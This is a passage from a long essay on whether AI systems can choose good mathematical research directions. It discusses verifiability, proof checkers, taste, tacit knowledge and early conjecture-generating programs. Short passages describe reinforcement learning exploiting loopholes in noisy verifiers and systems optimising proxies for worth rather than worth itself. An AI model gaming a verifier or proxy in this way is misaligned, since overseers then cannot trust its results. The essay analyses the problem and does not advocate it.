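Here r is the reward for attempt y at problem x, and r̄ is the average reward in the batch. The last term, ∇ log p(y | x), is the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that raises the probability of that attempt fastest. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a lemma and Lean accepts four. Then r̄ is 0.25, each accepted proof gets a weight of 0.75, and each rejected one gets −0.25. If Lean rejects all 16, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. A continuous reward helps then, because some failures can still score higher than others.

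A noisy verifier causes a different problem by rewarding wrong attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a verifier accepts every right attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts one right answer and about ten wrong ones, so roughly 91% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Training then strengthens whatever fooled the verifier. Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel in a March 2026 interview (*Terence Tao*) that proof checkers must have no loopholes because reinforcement learning is "so good at finding these backdoors".

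A verifier can also guide the search for a single answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works much like FunSearch, keeping the top 10% of its candidates and repeating the process tens of thousands of times, according to The Dong-A Ilbo. On 67 problems, it mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and improved on some. Wei's example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons satisfies all five of his conditions. Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told the newspaper that even if eight of ten such solutions are wrong, the other two can lead to new research. That failure rate is acceptable because the solutions are easy to check.

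Kim describes both methods as search. AlphaEvolve searches for a solution that passes the verifier, while reinforcement learning searches for a way of answering that produces such solutions.

### A lemma and a research direction

The table applies Wei's conditions to a typical posed problem and to a typical decision about what to study.

| Condition | Proving a stated lemma in Lean | Choosing a research direction |
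|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Partly: experts agree on extreme cases and dispute many others |
| Fast | Yes, usually seconds | No, often years or decades |
| Scalable | Yes, with more computers | No, each trial takes years of mathematicians' work |
| Low noise | Yes, if the formal statement is right | No, the outcome also depends on who took up the direction and what else they knew |
| Continuous reward | Not for one attempt | Partly: people can rank directions, but their rankings differ |

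The lemma nearly meets even the last condition, because the share of attempts that succeed gives a graded score. The research direction doesn't fully meet any of the conditions.

Speed is one large difference between checking proofs and judging research programmes. A checker that takes one minute per proof and runs all year checks 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600 proofs. If mathematicians can judge a research programme only after ten years, following one programme yields 0.1 judgements a year, so the checker gives results about 5.3 million times as often.

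A minute is a cautious estimate of the time needed to check a lemma. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, lists 33.7 minutes of processor time for the official checker to check the whole Mathlib library. The fastest checker that can check all of it takes 63 seconds. Both correctly classified all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs in the test suite, so the noise is also very low.

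The ratio still overstates the disadvantage somewhat. Following 1,000 programmes at once would give 100 verdicts a year on average, although the first would not arrive for ten years and the work would occupy thousands of mathematicians. The history of a programme also contains much more information than a verdict on a proof, which is just a yes or a no. It shows, for example, which lemmas proved useful and where people got stuck.

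Human mathematicians face the same delay. Someone who pursues one ten-year programme at a time completes about four in a career, and nobody could learn much from four outcomes. Yet some mathematicians repeatedly choose well, so they must have learned mostly from something else, perhaps their teachers, the literature, or early signs that a direction is working. An AI system might be able to learn from some of the same things, so the delay does not show that it can't learn to choose.

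### Why the explanation alone predicts a lag

The strict forecast requires only two claims. The first, which is Wei's, is that AI improves faster at tasks that satisfy more of his conditions. The second is that choosing research directions satisfies far fewer of them than proving lemmas does. If both are true, AI will, other things being equal, become good at choosing directions later than at proving. Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", being much more capable at verifiable tasks than at others.

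If AI mastered proofs because they are easy to check, the rest of mathematics, which is harder to check, should take longer. It would therefore be a mistake to use this explanation to argue that AI will soon master the rest. We can't infer how much longer it will take, because "proportional" has no units. We also can't infer that the lag will last forever, because Wei's claim that AI will solve what is easy to verify doesn't cover tasks that are hard to verify.

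Patel suggested a parallel in the history of science. Newton published his *Principia* in 1687, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, although Darwin's theory seems conceptually simpler. Newton could test his equations against the Moon's distance and orbital period, whereas the evidence for natural selection was cumulative and retrospective. If this difference explains why Newton's theory came first, ease of checking affects human discovery too. But this is only one comparison, and Tao replied that persuasion also mattered. Darwin also developed his theory without a quick way to test it.

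Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, took a similar view of current systems in a discussion that OpenAI summarised. They thought that AI could help with little-studied mathematical problems, especially where verification is strong, but that frontier research still depended on human judgment and careful goal-setting.

### Copernicus, Kepler and late verdicts

Tao's account of early astronomy is a hard case for training a system to choose research directions. In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the planets travel around the Sun in circles. Ptolemy's older theory put the Earth at the centre, and astronomers had been adding corrections to it for more than a millennium. According to Tao, Copernicus's theory was much simpler but predicted the planets' positions less accurately.

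Kepler changed this using the observations of Tycho Brahe, which Tao says were ten times more precise than any before them. After years of work he found that the orbits are ellipses, which made the Sun-centred theory the more accurate one. He published this in 1609, 66 years after Copernicus's book. Aristarchus had already proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC. Patel recounts that critics expected the stars to appear to shift if the Earth moved, and saw no shift. Their reasoning was correct, but the stars were too far away for anyone to notice the shift.

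Suppose someone in 1550 had rewarded a system for choosing astronomical theories that predicted accurately. That reward would have favoured adding more corrections to Ptolemy's theory. Besides the long wait for reliable evidence, the early results would have been misleading.

A bad direction can also look good for a long time. Johann Bode found a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, which Tao describes as a shifted geometric progression. Uranus, discovered in 1781, fitted the formula, and so did Ceres, discovered in 1801. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, was far from the predicted distance, and Tao calls the formula a numerical fluke.

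Kepler could test his own ideas much faster once he had Brahe's data. He had hoped that the five Platonic solids would explain the spacing of the planets, but his predictions differed from the data by about 10%. Patel compares him to a "high-temperature LLM", a language model set to produce varied and often unlikely answers, and argues that AI could make similar guesses for decades as long as it had data to check them against. That seems plausible for Kepler's work, but Brahe's data did not exist in 1543, when the choice was whether to work on a Sun-centred system at all.

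Later observations can overturn a theory in astronomy but not a valid proof in mathematics, so a theorem's truth does not go in and out of favour as Copernicus's theory did, though its worth can still rise and fall. A new framework may be clumsier than established methods for years before it lets anyone prove something they could not prove otherwise.

Someone who valued simplicity might have chosen correctly in 1543, because the simplicity of Copernicus's theory was visible at once, and this gives some hope that worth has early signs. But the same preference could have favoured circular orbits and the Platonic solids, which were both wrong. Tao thinks a result's worth depends on the future and on the surrounding culture. Base ten, for example, is useful largely because everyone uses it. He concludes that judging worth "may never be something that you can just reinforcement learn", as one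 can for more localised problems.

### Expensive verdicts and missing standards

People often describe a task as "hard to verify" without saying why. Researchers broadly agree on what would show that Wei's diet was healthy, but they would need years of observations from many people. Other tasks are hard to verify because there is no agreed standard. If two mathematicians disagree about which of two correct proofs is more beautiful, more observations may not settle it, because they may want different things from a proof.

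The difference affects how much AI progress can help. Money, better instruments or automation can make a hard-to-reach verdict easier to reach. If AI could do much of the follow-up research itself, for instance, mathematicians might not have to wait ten years to see where a question leads. But more computing does not create a standard where people have none. Someone would first have to choose one, or train the system on a particular group's preferences.

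Problem selection has both difficulties. Checking whether anyone has already answered a question takes fairly little work. Finding out whether it is feasible can take a lot, though a solution proves that it is. Historians can eventually observe how much later work a question led to, but that work is slow to emerge. Whether it was worth having is partly a matter of judgment. Almost every mathematician would rank the Riemann hypothesis above a conjecture about the last digit of the googolth prime, but far fewer would agree on how to rank two respectable directions in the same field.

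Verifying a choice of problem therefore mostly takes a lot of effort when the options differ greatly in worth, and there is no agreed standard for it when they differ only slightly. Many everyday choices are probably between problems of similar worth. For founding a major programme, the effort seems to be the bigger obstacle, because mathematicians tend to agree eventually about the great successes. Even then, nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved by working on something else.

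### Does skill at proving carry over?

The extended forecast depends on a way around slow and noisy verdicts. One possibility is transfer, where training on tasks that are easy to check also improves performance on tasks that are not. OpenAI's researchers have argued for this publicly.

Sebastian Bubeck argues, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, that one mistake can invalidate a long proof, so a system that writes such proofs must be able to find and fix its own errors. He wants to carry that ability over to fields such as biology and materials science. He compares this to education, where students learn mathematics mainly to learn to think logically. He also says that OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics.

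He and his colleague Ernest Ryu offer evidence from mathematics. Ryu used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem about Nesterov's method, an optimisation algorithm, in twelve hours over three evenings, after spending more than 40 hours on it without AI and getting nowhere. Ryu caught the errors himself, though, and steered the conversation towards promising directions. Bubeck also cites more than ten new solutions to Erdős problems. These results show that the models can do mathematics, but not that this ability transfers to anything else.

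In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the stronger claim that there is "definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research. He points out that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained in mathematics or other theoretical fields. This is evidence about people rather than AI, and it doesn't show that the training caused their success, because people who are good at research may be more likely to study mathematics.

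He also says that internal models have produced a few minor but useful research ideas, and that OpenAI has seen "very encouraging signs" when extending reinforcement learning to more general tasks. He gives no measurements for either. He was impressed by an unreleased model's work on First Proof, where it found ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to find in a week or two, although the organisers had posed those problems.

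According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's International Mathematical Olympiad team described general-purpose techniques for hard-to-verify tasks, with uses far beyond competition mathematics. An olympiad proof in prose is harder to grade than a numerical answer, so success there is some evidence that training can work when answers are harder to check. But graders still agree on what counts as a correct proof and can judge one quickly.

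The argument has a serious gap because a proof checker doesn't measure what a theorem is worth. A model could learn to prove every theorem people gave it and still have no basis for preferring one to another. After Alpöge's announcement, Understanding AI raised the similar possibility that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Pachocki has a good reply, which is that long problems are not entirely separate from open-ended ones. If a problem takes a year, the final test may be clear, but what to do on the first day is "a very open-ended problem". A system has to choose lemmas, invent definitions and abandon bad approaches, and rewarding the final proof also rewards the choices that led to it. Claude's proposal about the length of the chain in the Riemann proof was one such choice. In March, Tao still thought that AI tools were very bad at identifying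 useful intermediate stages, but the Riemann proof suggests that they have improved since.

However, a year-long attempt at a problem gets only one final verdict, so the training signal becomes scarcer as the choices become more like those in real research. Pachocki accepts that models must learn to evaluate partial progress, and he thinks ordinary training on text already gives them some idea of what good partial work looks like. Long problems also still have a fixed target. Choosing a lemma because it helps to prove a theorem is easier to learn than choosing the theorem, and nobody has shown that skill at one produces skill at the other. Skill at solving posed problems seems likely to transfer to choices within a problem, but there is little evidence yet that it transfers to starting a research programme.

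### Can a proxy stand in for worth?

A second way to get the extended forecast is to replace the slow verdict with a quick one. Kim notes that a weakly verifiable problem may break into strongly verifiable parts, so a system might make progress by creating its own checks for those parts. Tao suggests that citations or conference mentions might contain measurable "footprints" of fruitful work. Some programs already use proxies to rank the conjectures they generate.

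Training on a proxy could teach a system to produce questions that satisfy the proxy but aren't worth asking. Suppose that one generated question in 100 is good, as in Srivastava's anecdote about his colleague. A proxy that accepts every good question and 10% of the others would accept one good question and about ten bad ones. If all eleven were rewarded, most of the rewards would go to bad questions. Citations are an imperfect proxy even before anyone trains on them. Tao recalled a study that traced copied typos in reference lists to estimate how often scientists cite papers without checking them.

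But a proxy can also be used as a filter instead of a training reward. The same proxy would cut 100 questions to eleven, which a mathematician could read in an afternoon. Funding committees and journals also rely on imperfect signs of worth, and mathematics has still progressed. The proxy's errors matter more the harder a system optimises for it. Filtering could make AI a useful source of questions quite soon, but the programme wouldn't be AI-originated because a person would still make the final choice. Removing the person would require a proxy that keeps working when a system optimises for it directly, which is when proxies are least reliable.

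### Learning from old outcomes

The ten-year delay applies only to new directions, because we already know how old ones turned out. A developer could give a model the mathematical literature up to 1990, ask it which directions would flourish by 2010, and reward the correct predictions. The developer could check thousands of these predictions at once against what happened.

Tao doubts that history provides enough data for this. We have "one timeline", he says, with perhaps 100 stories about turning points in it. He thinks we might have a decent chance of learning to measure progress if we could compare a million alien civilisations that had developed science in different orders. The data also have other problems. Successful questions leave far more evidence than those that people dropped early, and the many directions that mathematicians never tried leave none. A model trained on later books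 may also have memorised which questions became famous without being able to identify a promising one in advance.

Some of these problems look manageable. Tao's figure refers to major turning points, but there are also many thousands of ordinary papers and conjectures with known outcomes. Developers can test foresight instead of memory by withholding everything written after a chosen date. Tao suggests creating "mini-universes", in which small AI systems develop their own strategies for simple problems. Researchers could run many of these and compare the results, which they can't do with human history. But it is unclear whether strategies that work in basic arithmetic would help anyone choose a direction in modern geometry.

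Researchers can test this premise without waiting decades because the data already exist, and they have begun to test whether models can judge research in advance. Success on ordinary papers would be evidence that AI can choose sensible next steps, but weaker evidence that it can found a research programme, because the most important new directions may resemble little in the record. For example, when Copernicus published his sun-centred model in 1543, the record consisted largely of more than a thousand years of successful corrections to Ptolemy, so a system trained on it would probably have recommended another correction.

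## Taste and tacit knowledge as reasons for a lasting gap

One explanation of why AI might have trouble choosing research questions is that it takes a long time to learn whether a question was a good one. Many mathematicians argue instead that machines lack taste or tacit knowledge, two explanations that people often conflate. Those who cite taste see choosing well as a trained skill at ranking questions, while those who cite tacit knowledge think it depends on unwritten knowledge that people pick up by working alongside those who already have it.

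A person can have taste without tacit knowledge, or the reverse. A nurse with little tacit knowledge can use a published scoring system to rank patients well by how urgently they need a doctor. A cyclist has tacit knowledge of how to balance but ranks nothing. The remedies also differ, since a system without taste needs good rankings to learn from, while a system without tacit knowledge needs something that the mathematical literature leaves out.

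### Poincaré's sieve

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the classic argument that mathematical invention is "discernment, choice." Anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but there are infinitely many combinations and most are of no interest. Creating mathematics means making the few useful combinations and avoiding the rest. The useful ones point to a general law or to an unsuspected connection between known facts. The most fruitful often join distant fields, although most combinations of that kind are useless.

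His main example was his own work on what he called Fuchsian functions. He spent fifteen days trying to prove that no such functions existed. Then one night black coffee kept him awake, and by morning he had found a class of them. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once but checked the result only when he got home.

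Poincaré proposed that the unconscious mind blindly forms a great many combinations, and that a sense of mathematical beauty, which he called a "delicate sieve", lets only the harmonious ones into consciousness. He thought no machine could have this sense, because the rules for choosing are "felt rather than formulated".

FunSearch works roughly by generating candidates blindly and then filtering them, so the filter is the only part of this process that looks out of a machine's reach. Poincaré objected that nobody can state the rules a mechanical filter would need. This is a good objection to a filter that a programmer writes by hand, but a much weaker one to a filter that a system learns from examples, because then nobody has to state the rules.

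Poincaré's sense of beauty was also an imperfect guide. He admitted that some of his sudden certainties turned out to be wrong, and that the false ideas would almost always have been elegant if they had been true. So his sense of beauty seems to have responded to elegance, which usually but not always goes with usefulness. Most of his examples also concern finding a way forward on a question he was already studying, so they are better evidence about choosing ideas within a problem than about choosing the problem.

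Jacques Hadamard, who had proved the prime number theorem, later wrote an essay on invention. In its introduction, he quotes the view that invention in the arts or sciences is "but a special case", and that people use as much imagination in practical, industrial and military life. If that is right, mathematical selection may be less special than Poincaré thought, and AI's progress at other inventive tasks is evidence about it.

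### Taste before and after the outcome

In *What is good mathematics?*, Tao lists 21 qualities that can make mathematics good. They include taste, which he illustrates with a research goal that is interesting in itself and affects important topics, and vision, which he illustrates with a long-range and fruitful programme. He says these qualities have no obvious overall ranking and mathematicians disagree about how much weight each deserves. So if taste is an ability to rank questions, there is more than one good ranking. Tao thinks this variety is healthy, because a field that pursues only one or two of the qualities risks declining. A system trained on one school's preferences could therefore narrow mathematics if everyone used it, even if those preferences were good.

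Tao's main example begins with arithmetic progressions, sequences of evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Bartel van der Waerden proved that if you colour the whole numbers with finitely many colours, at least one colour contains progressions as long as you like. But his proof gave an enormous estimate of how far you might have to count before finding one of a given length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán "had the good mathematical taste", as Tao puts it, to look for better estimates. In 1936 they conjectured that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers has arbitrarily long progressions.

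Endre Szemerédi proved this in 1975, and mathematicians later found three more proofs that use very different methods. Ben Green and Tao drew on several of these to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long progressions, which was one of the questions that had motivated Erdős and Turán. The most ambitious of the Erdős–Turán conjectures was false, but the counterexample was useful because it ruled out many elementary approaches to the others.

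Tao already knew the outcome when he called this an example of taste. He accepts that it is hard to predict which mathematics will have such consequences, but he thinks mathematicians have "some undefinable sense" that a piece of work is "on to something". One success can't show how reliable that sense is, because we would also need to know how often mathematicians have felt the same way about work that led nowhere.

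Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, explains why he values a problem that nobody had solved at the time. Let R(k) be the smallest number of people for which there must be either k who all know each other or k who are all strangers, whoever knows whom. For example, R(3) = 6. Mathematicians knew that

2^(k/2) ≤ R(k) ≤ 4^k

and had hardly improved on either bound. Gowers had spent many months trying to replace the 4 with a smaller number. He was almost embarrassed to admit it, because many mathematicians would call this a puzzle.

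His reason was that the proof of the upper bound throws away most of the network of people and concentrates on the neighbourhoods of a few. A better bound seemed to need an argument about the whole network, and nobody had a model for such an argument. He concluded that a solution was "almost bound to introduce a major new technique". (Marcelo Campos and three colleagues finally proved a bound with a number below 4 in 2023.)

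In this case, the reasons behind a judgment of taste fit into a paragraph that a language model can read. Gowers became convinced of them partly by trying the problem and failing, as many others had. People rarely publish failed attempts, so a model can't learn much about them from the literature. But AI systems can make their own failed attempts much faster than people can, and developers can keep a full record of them.

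Some mathematicians don't seem to choose problems by ranking them. Gowers quotes a 1984 interview in which Michael Atiyah was asked how he selected a problem to study. Atiyah replied that the question "presupposes an answer". He said he moved around "in the mathematical waters", talked to people and followed up whatever emerged. He had never started with a particular goal, "except the goal of understanding mathematics". If many founders of research programmes work this way, asking an AI system to rank a list of questions tests only part of what they do.

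### What the papers leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, wrote that "indefinable powers of thought" determine the progress of science at every stage. He thought no rules could explain how someone finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. In an essay on problem solving, collected in *The Competitiveness of Nations in a Global Knowledge-Based Economy*, he described seeing a problem as "a definite addition to knowledge". Someone who sees a problem has guessed that a situation has a hidden aspect and uses its visible features as clues. On this view, recognising a good problem is a discovery made before any solution.

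In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston applied a similar idea to mathematics. He described a popular picture in which mathematicians start from definitions and then look for proofs of important statements. He objected that this picture "doesn't explain the source of the questions". He thought mathematical knowledge lies in the minds and social relations of the people who think about a topic, and that written documents support it but are "not really primary".

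Thurston's evidence came from how mathematicians communicate. One specialist can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in minutes, with gestures and drawings. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, and a paper on it runs to 15 or 20 pages that specialists need hours or days to read. Writers translate their ideas into symbols and logic, and readers have to translate them back. For example, people can think of a derivative as a slope, a speed, or what they would see by looking at a graph through ever stronger microscopes. Thurston said the differences between such ideas begin to disappear when people turn them into formal definitions.

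Gowers gives a good example of knowledge that is not in a theorem's statement. Erdős proved the lower bound for R(k) by tossing a coin for every pair of people to decide whether they know each other. Among 32 people there are 64,512,240 groups of ten. Each group contains 45 pairs, so the chance that a given group consists entirely of acquaintances or entirely of strangers is 2 × (1/2)^45. The expected number of such groups is about 0.000004. Since this is below one, at least one arrangement of 32 people has no such group, so R(10) is more than 32.

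According to Gowers, Erdős's proof is famous because it taught people the principle of trying a random example when the best one seems to need to be spread out evenly. He argues that vague principles like this organise his field the way deep theorems organise others. A reader could follow the proof without noticing the principle. But Gowers states it in a sentence, so people can evidently write down some of what the papers leave out.

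Thurston's essay is also less general than people often assume. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was defending his own way of working. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his geometrization conjecture, which concerns the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they called him "a mathematician of extraordinary power" but said he should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to others' needs. Thurston said that written documents seem to matter much more in some algebraic fields than in geometry. If tacit knowledge is the obstacle for AI, we should expect AI to choose good questions in those fields first.

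His own career also fits badly with the idea that people learn to choose good questions through apprenticeship. He wrote that he spent several years learning alone and developing his own mental models. His geometrization conjecture went against 30 years of trends in topology, and topologists took a while to understand what it meant or why it mattered, so he could not simply have learned it from their shared knowledge, written or unwritten. He later tried to put his real thoughts into notes, which he sent to about 1,200 people. Readers found them inspiring, but a typical complaint was that a seminar had needed three weeks to work out the details of one section. Readers could therefore get some of his private understanding from text, but only with a lot of work.

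### An argument for a lasting gap

These ideas support an argument with four premises:

1. Choosing good research questions depends on knowledge that mathematicians have not written down.
2. AI models learn from text and from grades on their own output.
3. Neither text nor grades provide that knowledge.
4. Nothing else will provide it soon.

If all four are true, AI won't soon be good at choosing questions, however many posed problems it solves.

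The first premise is true of many good choices, but "tacit" has several meanings. It can mean that nobody has stated rules for a skill, that no text contains the knowledge behind it, or that no text could. Poincaré and Polanyi argue mainly that nobody can state the rules. The argument for a lasting gap requires a stronger claim, because a model can learn from examples without being given rules.

The second premise is roughly right if "text" covers more than published papers. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites practitioners who say that training on the literature and online forums gave disappointing results, and that AI companies had to commission new material from mathematicians. If this second-hand account is accurate, the existing literature leaves out something useful, but mathematicians can write some of it down when paid to. Long conversations with experts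 may contain more of it. Alpöge's six weeks of work with Claude were a little like an apprenticeship, although a model would keep the lessons only if its developer trained it on the conversations or gave it some other lasting record.

The third premise has the most evidence against it. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao says that AlphaZero, a program that learned go and chess by playing against itself, had in some sense developed a "sense of smell" for positions. It could judge which side a position favoured but couldn't explain why. Go players had spent centuries acquiring this kind of judgement and could only partly explain it, so a machine can learn judgement that nobody has fully put into words. However, every game of go ends with a winner, which gave AlphaZero unlimited reliable feedback. Research programmes don't provide that, so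 AlphaZero's success doesn't show that a system could learn the same kind of judgement about them.

Text may also contain knowledge that nobody put there on purpose. In a late 2022 comment on the post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* on Peter Woit's blog, Eric Lehman described a small language model trained on statements such as "California is west of Nevada". It learns a kind of map, although no single statement contains one. Mathematicians similarly reveal some of what they value by what they cite, generalise and return to. A model that predicts their writing well may learn a good deal about their preferences.

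These preferences would reflect the whole community, including its bad habits. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) jokes that language models have learned to prove things by citation and authority "all too well". Thurston complained that mathematicians follow fads because they don't like to be lonely. A model with typical taste could probably suggest reasonable next steps, but it would probably have agreed with most topologists that hyperbolic geometry, the basis of Thurston's conjecture, was a side branch.

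Polanyi thought that tacit powers matter at every stage of science, which makes the third premise harder to defend. Mathematicians also rely on intuition when they look for proofs. If models could not learn what people know only tacitly, they should have had great difficulty finding proofs, and they have found many. Proof checkers helped train them, but the fact that people rely on tacit knowledge for a task is still poor evidence that AI won't learn to do it.

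The fourth premise is a forecast about training methods, and Collas gives a good reason for it. He says that a system trained to rank ideas optimises an existing proxy, whereas mathematics favours ideas that people can build on, a quality nobody can observe at the time of ranking. But this is the problem of slow verdicts again, so the argument from tacit knowledge relies on the strict verifiability forecast. Collas himself says that he knows of nothing that prevents a system from proposing its own definitions, and that he "would not bet against scale".

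Human students also acquire the relevant knowledge within a few years, from conversations, reading and failed attempts, long before any research programme of their own has succeeded or failed. The knowledge can therefore probably be learned, though people may be much better than current models at learning from so little. Researchers have begun to train models to judge research directly. The argument explains fairly well why AI might lag at choosing questions today, but it gives little reason to expect the lag to last.

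### Hairer, Tao and Shor

Mathematicians' statements about what AI can't do go out of date quickly. In February 2026, before any of the year's best-known results, Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014, told a worried high school student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). He said he hadn't seen a language model come up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". In June, according to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), he said that everybody was impressed, but that checking the models' work took a lot of effort and that they didn't write "in an honest way".

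Hairer's February claim is about having new ideas, not choosing among them. The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof could be a counterexample, if mathematicians decide that it is a new concept and that Claude contributed enough of it. The scarcity of new definitions in the random sample of conjectures fits his claim better. It is unclear whether the autumn's results have changed his mind.

Tao's remarks about "smell" are mostly about proofs. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) use the word for an experienced mathematician's first impression of how convincing an argument is, before checking its steps. The Decoder reports that Tao said AI lacked this sense and struggled to notice when it had taken a wrong turn. The article is undated but discusses OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. By August 2026 Collas thought that models could identify wrong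 directions of thought, so this gap has probably narrowed. Johnson reports that in June Tao was still comparing human experts to mountain climbers who patiently scout the terrain, and contrasting this with jumping. Tao's comment on the Navier–Stokes proof in November doesn't show whether he has changed his mind.

In the discussion on Woit's blog, the computer scientist Peter Shor wrote that he found it remarkable how often a theorem from one area of mathematics is exactly the right tool for another. His gut feeling was that this happens because the people who developed the first area had good taste, and he asked whether it would keep happening if computers were free to choose new directions. He added that such a connection was almost the only sure sign he could think of that a direction had been worthwhile.

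Shor asked whether humans or machines would later find uses for mathematics that machines had chosen to develop. The unit distance result does not answer this, because OpenAI's model found a new use for number theory that humans had chosen to develop. Nobody can answer Shor's question until machines have chosen some mathematics and others have had time to use it. Shor made no prediction, so the autumn's results could not have refuted him, and it is unclear whether he now expects a particular answer.

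Lehman replied to Shor that machines might turn out to have better taste than people. No human can read as much as a large model, and wide knowledge of which mathematics has been useful before might help predict what will be useful next. He thought it would be funny if machines acquired a sense of what was worth proving while humans were still better at grinding out proofs. That order of events now looks unlikely because machines have since become very good at proofs, but his point about breadth still seems reasonable.

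Another commenter, who was working at OpenAI that year, joked that once machines could solve any problem people set them, mathematicians would have to fall back on saying that machines still lacked John von Neumann's taste. This is a real risk, because "taste" is vague enough for people to apply it to whatever AI can't yet do. But the emphasis on choice is not just a fallback, since Poincaré argued for it long before such machines existed.

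### Do models lack purposes?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI raised a different problem in June 2026, after his company's model had refuted the unit distance conjecture. He told Johnson that when he works on a problem, it is "part of a broader program", but "these models don't have broader agendas". A system that ranked questions well and had all the relevant tacit knowledge might still never start a research programme, because it had no aim beyond its current task.

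The idea that discovery requires purposes is old. Hadamard's introduction quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who credited humans alone with "initiative, independence and liberty". Polanyi thought that seeing a problem involved a personal commitment. In a passage quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he says a discoverer is filled with "a compelling sense of responsibility" for pursuing a hidden truth. Such commitment is useful because it keeps people working on a direction for years before there is much evidence that it will succeed.

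AI systems' writing does look different from mathematicians' writing. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. Ding trained a simple classifier on word frequencies for each of several features. The one for follow-up questions learned to distinguish papers about open problems from ordinary research papers. On that measure, the AI accounts scored 1.09 standard deviations lower than the human papers (95% interval 0.39 to 1.90). They scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on connecting different fields, which is relevant to taste because Poincaré thought the most fertile combinations join distant fields.

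This is weak evidence that models cannot have agendas. Ding stresses that the study compares texts, not the thinking behind them. An AI company that gives a model a famous problem and announces the solution has little reason to list new questions. The result could be entirely due to how people used the models.

AI systems seem to lack purpose largely because of how people use them. So far, their work has nearly always ended when they solved the assigned problem or gave up. A developer could instead give a system a general aim, such as understanding the distribution of the primes better, along with a lasting memory and a large budget. A resulting research programme could still be AI-originated, because the system would have to produce and choose the founding question. Human supervisors set similarly general aims when they tell a doctoral student to find something interesting in topology. Atiyah's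 only goal, understanding mathematics, was no more specific.

Claude's unrequested bound on the zeta zeros is weak evidence that a model can depart from its task. But Claude may have only failed at the task and reported what it had.

AI systems could still lack the ability to choose research questions well. A system that aimed to understand the primes would have to turn that aim into specific questions, then decide whether to continue after a year without progress, and both tasks require taste. Giving AI systems broader agendas would therefore not guarantee good research programmes, but it would make it much easier to see whether the systems can choose well.

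### What would close the gap

On the taste account, the gap would close if developers could train a system on enough reliable judgements of which questions were fruitful. These judgements could come from experts or from what later came of old questions. Shor's criterion would be a demanding test of success, because the system would have to choose directions whose results later proved useful in other fields.

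On the tacit-knowledge account, the missing knowledge comes from practice, so more rankings of published questions would not be enough. Developers would need records of what papers leave out, such as conversations at the blackboard, abandoned approaches and a supervisor's reasons for telling a student to drop a problem. Alternatively, a system could gain its own experience by working in one field for a long time and keeping track of what failed. Commissioned writing would help only with the knowledge that mathematicians can put into words.

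If AI systems lack purposes, the first step is to change how people use them. The systems would need a general aim, a memory that lasts between tasks, and permission to spend time on questions nobody has asked. Developers could try this with existing models, without waiting for a better way to train taste.

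## Programs that pose their own mathematical questions

Programs have posed their own mathematical questions since the 1970s. Nearly all combine a generator, which produces candidate concepts or statements, with a filter, which discards most of these candidates. Generating candidates is easy, so the quality of the output depends mostly on what the filter measures and who designed it.

### Four early programs

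Douglas Lenat finished the program AM in 1976 as a doctoral student at Stanford. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and made new ones by changing old ones. AM scored tasks for interest using 243 rules of thumb (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, 2025) that Lenat had written, and worked on the task with the highest score. One rule was to look at extreme cases, which led AM from the divisors of a number to the numbers with very few divisors, the primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM based its conjectures on patterns in examples and could not prove them.

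Mathematicians already knew nearly all of what Lenat's program AM found, and they did little with it. Computer scientists argued about how much of it Lenat had supplied himself. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that his published account didn't match the program, and that some important steps seemed to depend on special-purpose code. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that AM had worked largely because of the programming language Lisp. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs, and a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. As the concepts grew more complicated, their programs grew longer, and small changes rarely produced anything useful. So AM's apparent taste came partly from Lenat's rules and partly from Lisp, which happened to suit mathematics.

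Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston had more success with mathematicians in the 1980s. His program Graffiti stored a collection of graphs (networks of points joined by lines) and many quantities that describe a graph. It generated inequalities between these quantities and dropped any that failed for a stored graph. Many of the remaining inequalities were obvious, so Fajtlowicz added another filter, which kept a new inequality only if it gave a tighter bound than every earlier one for at least one stored graph.

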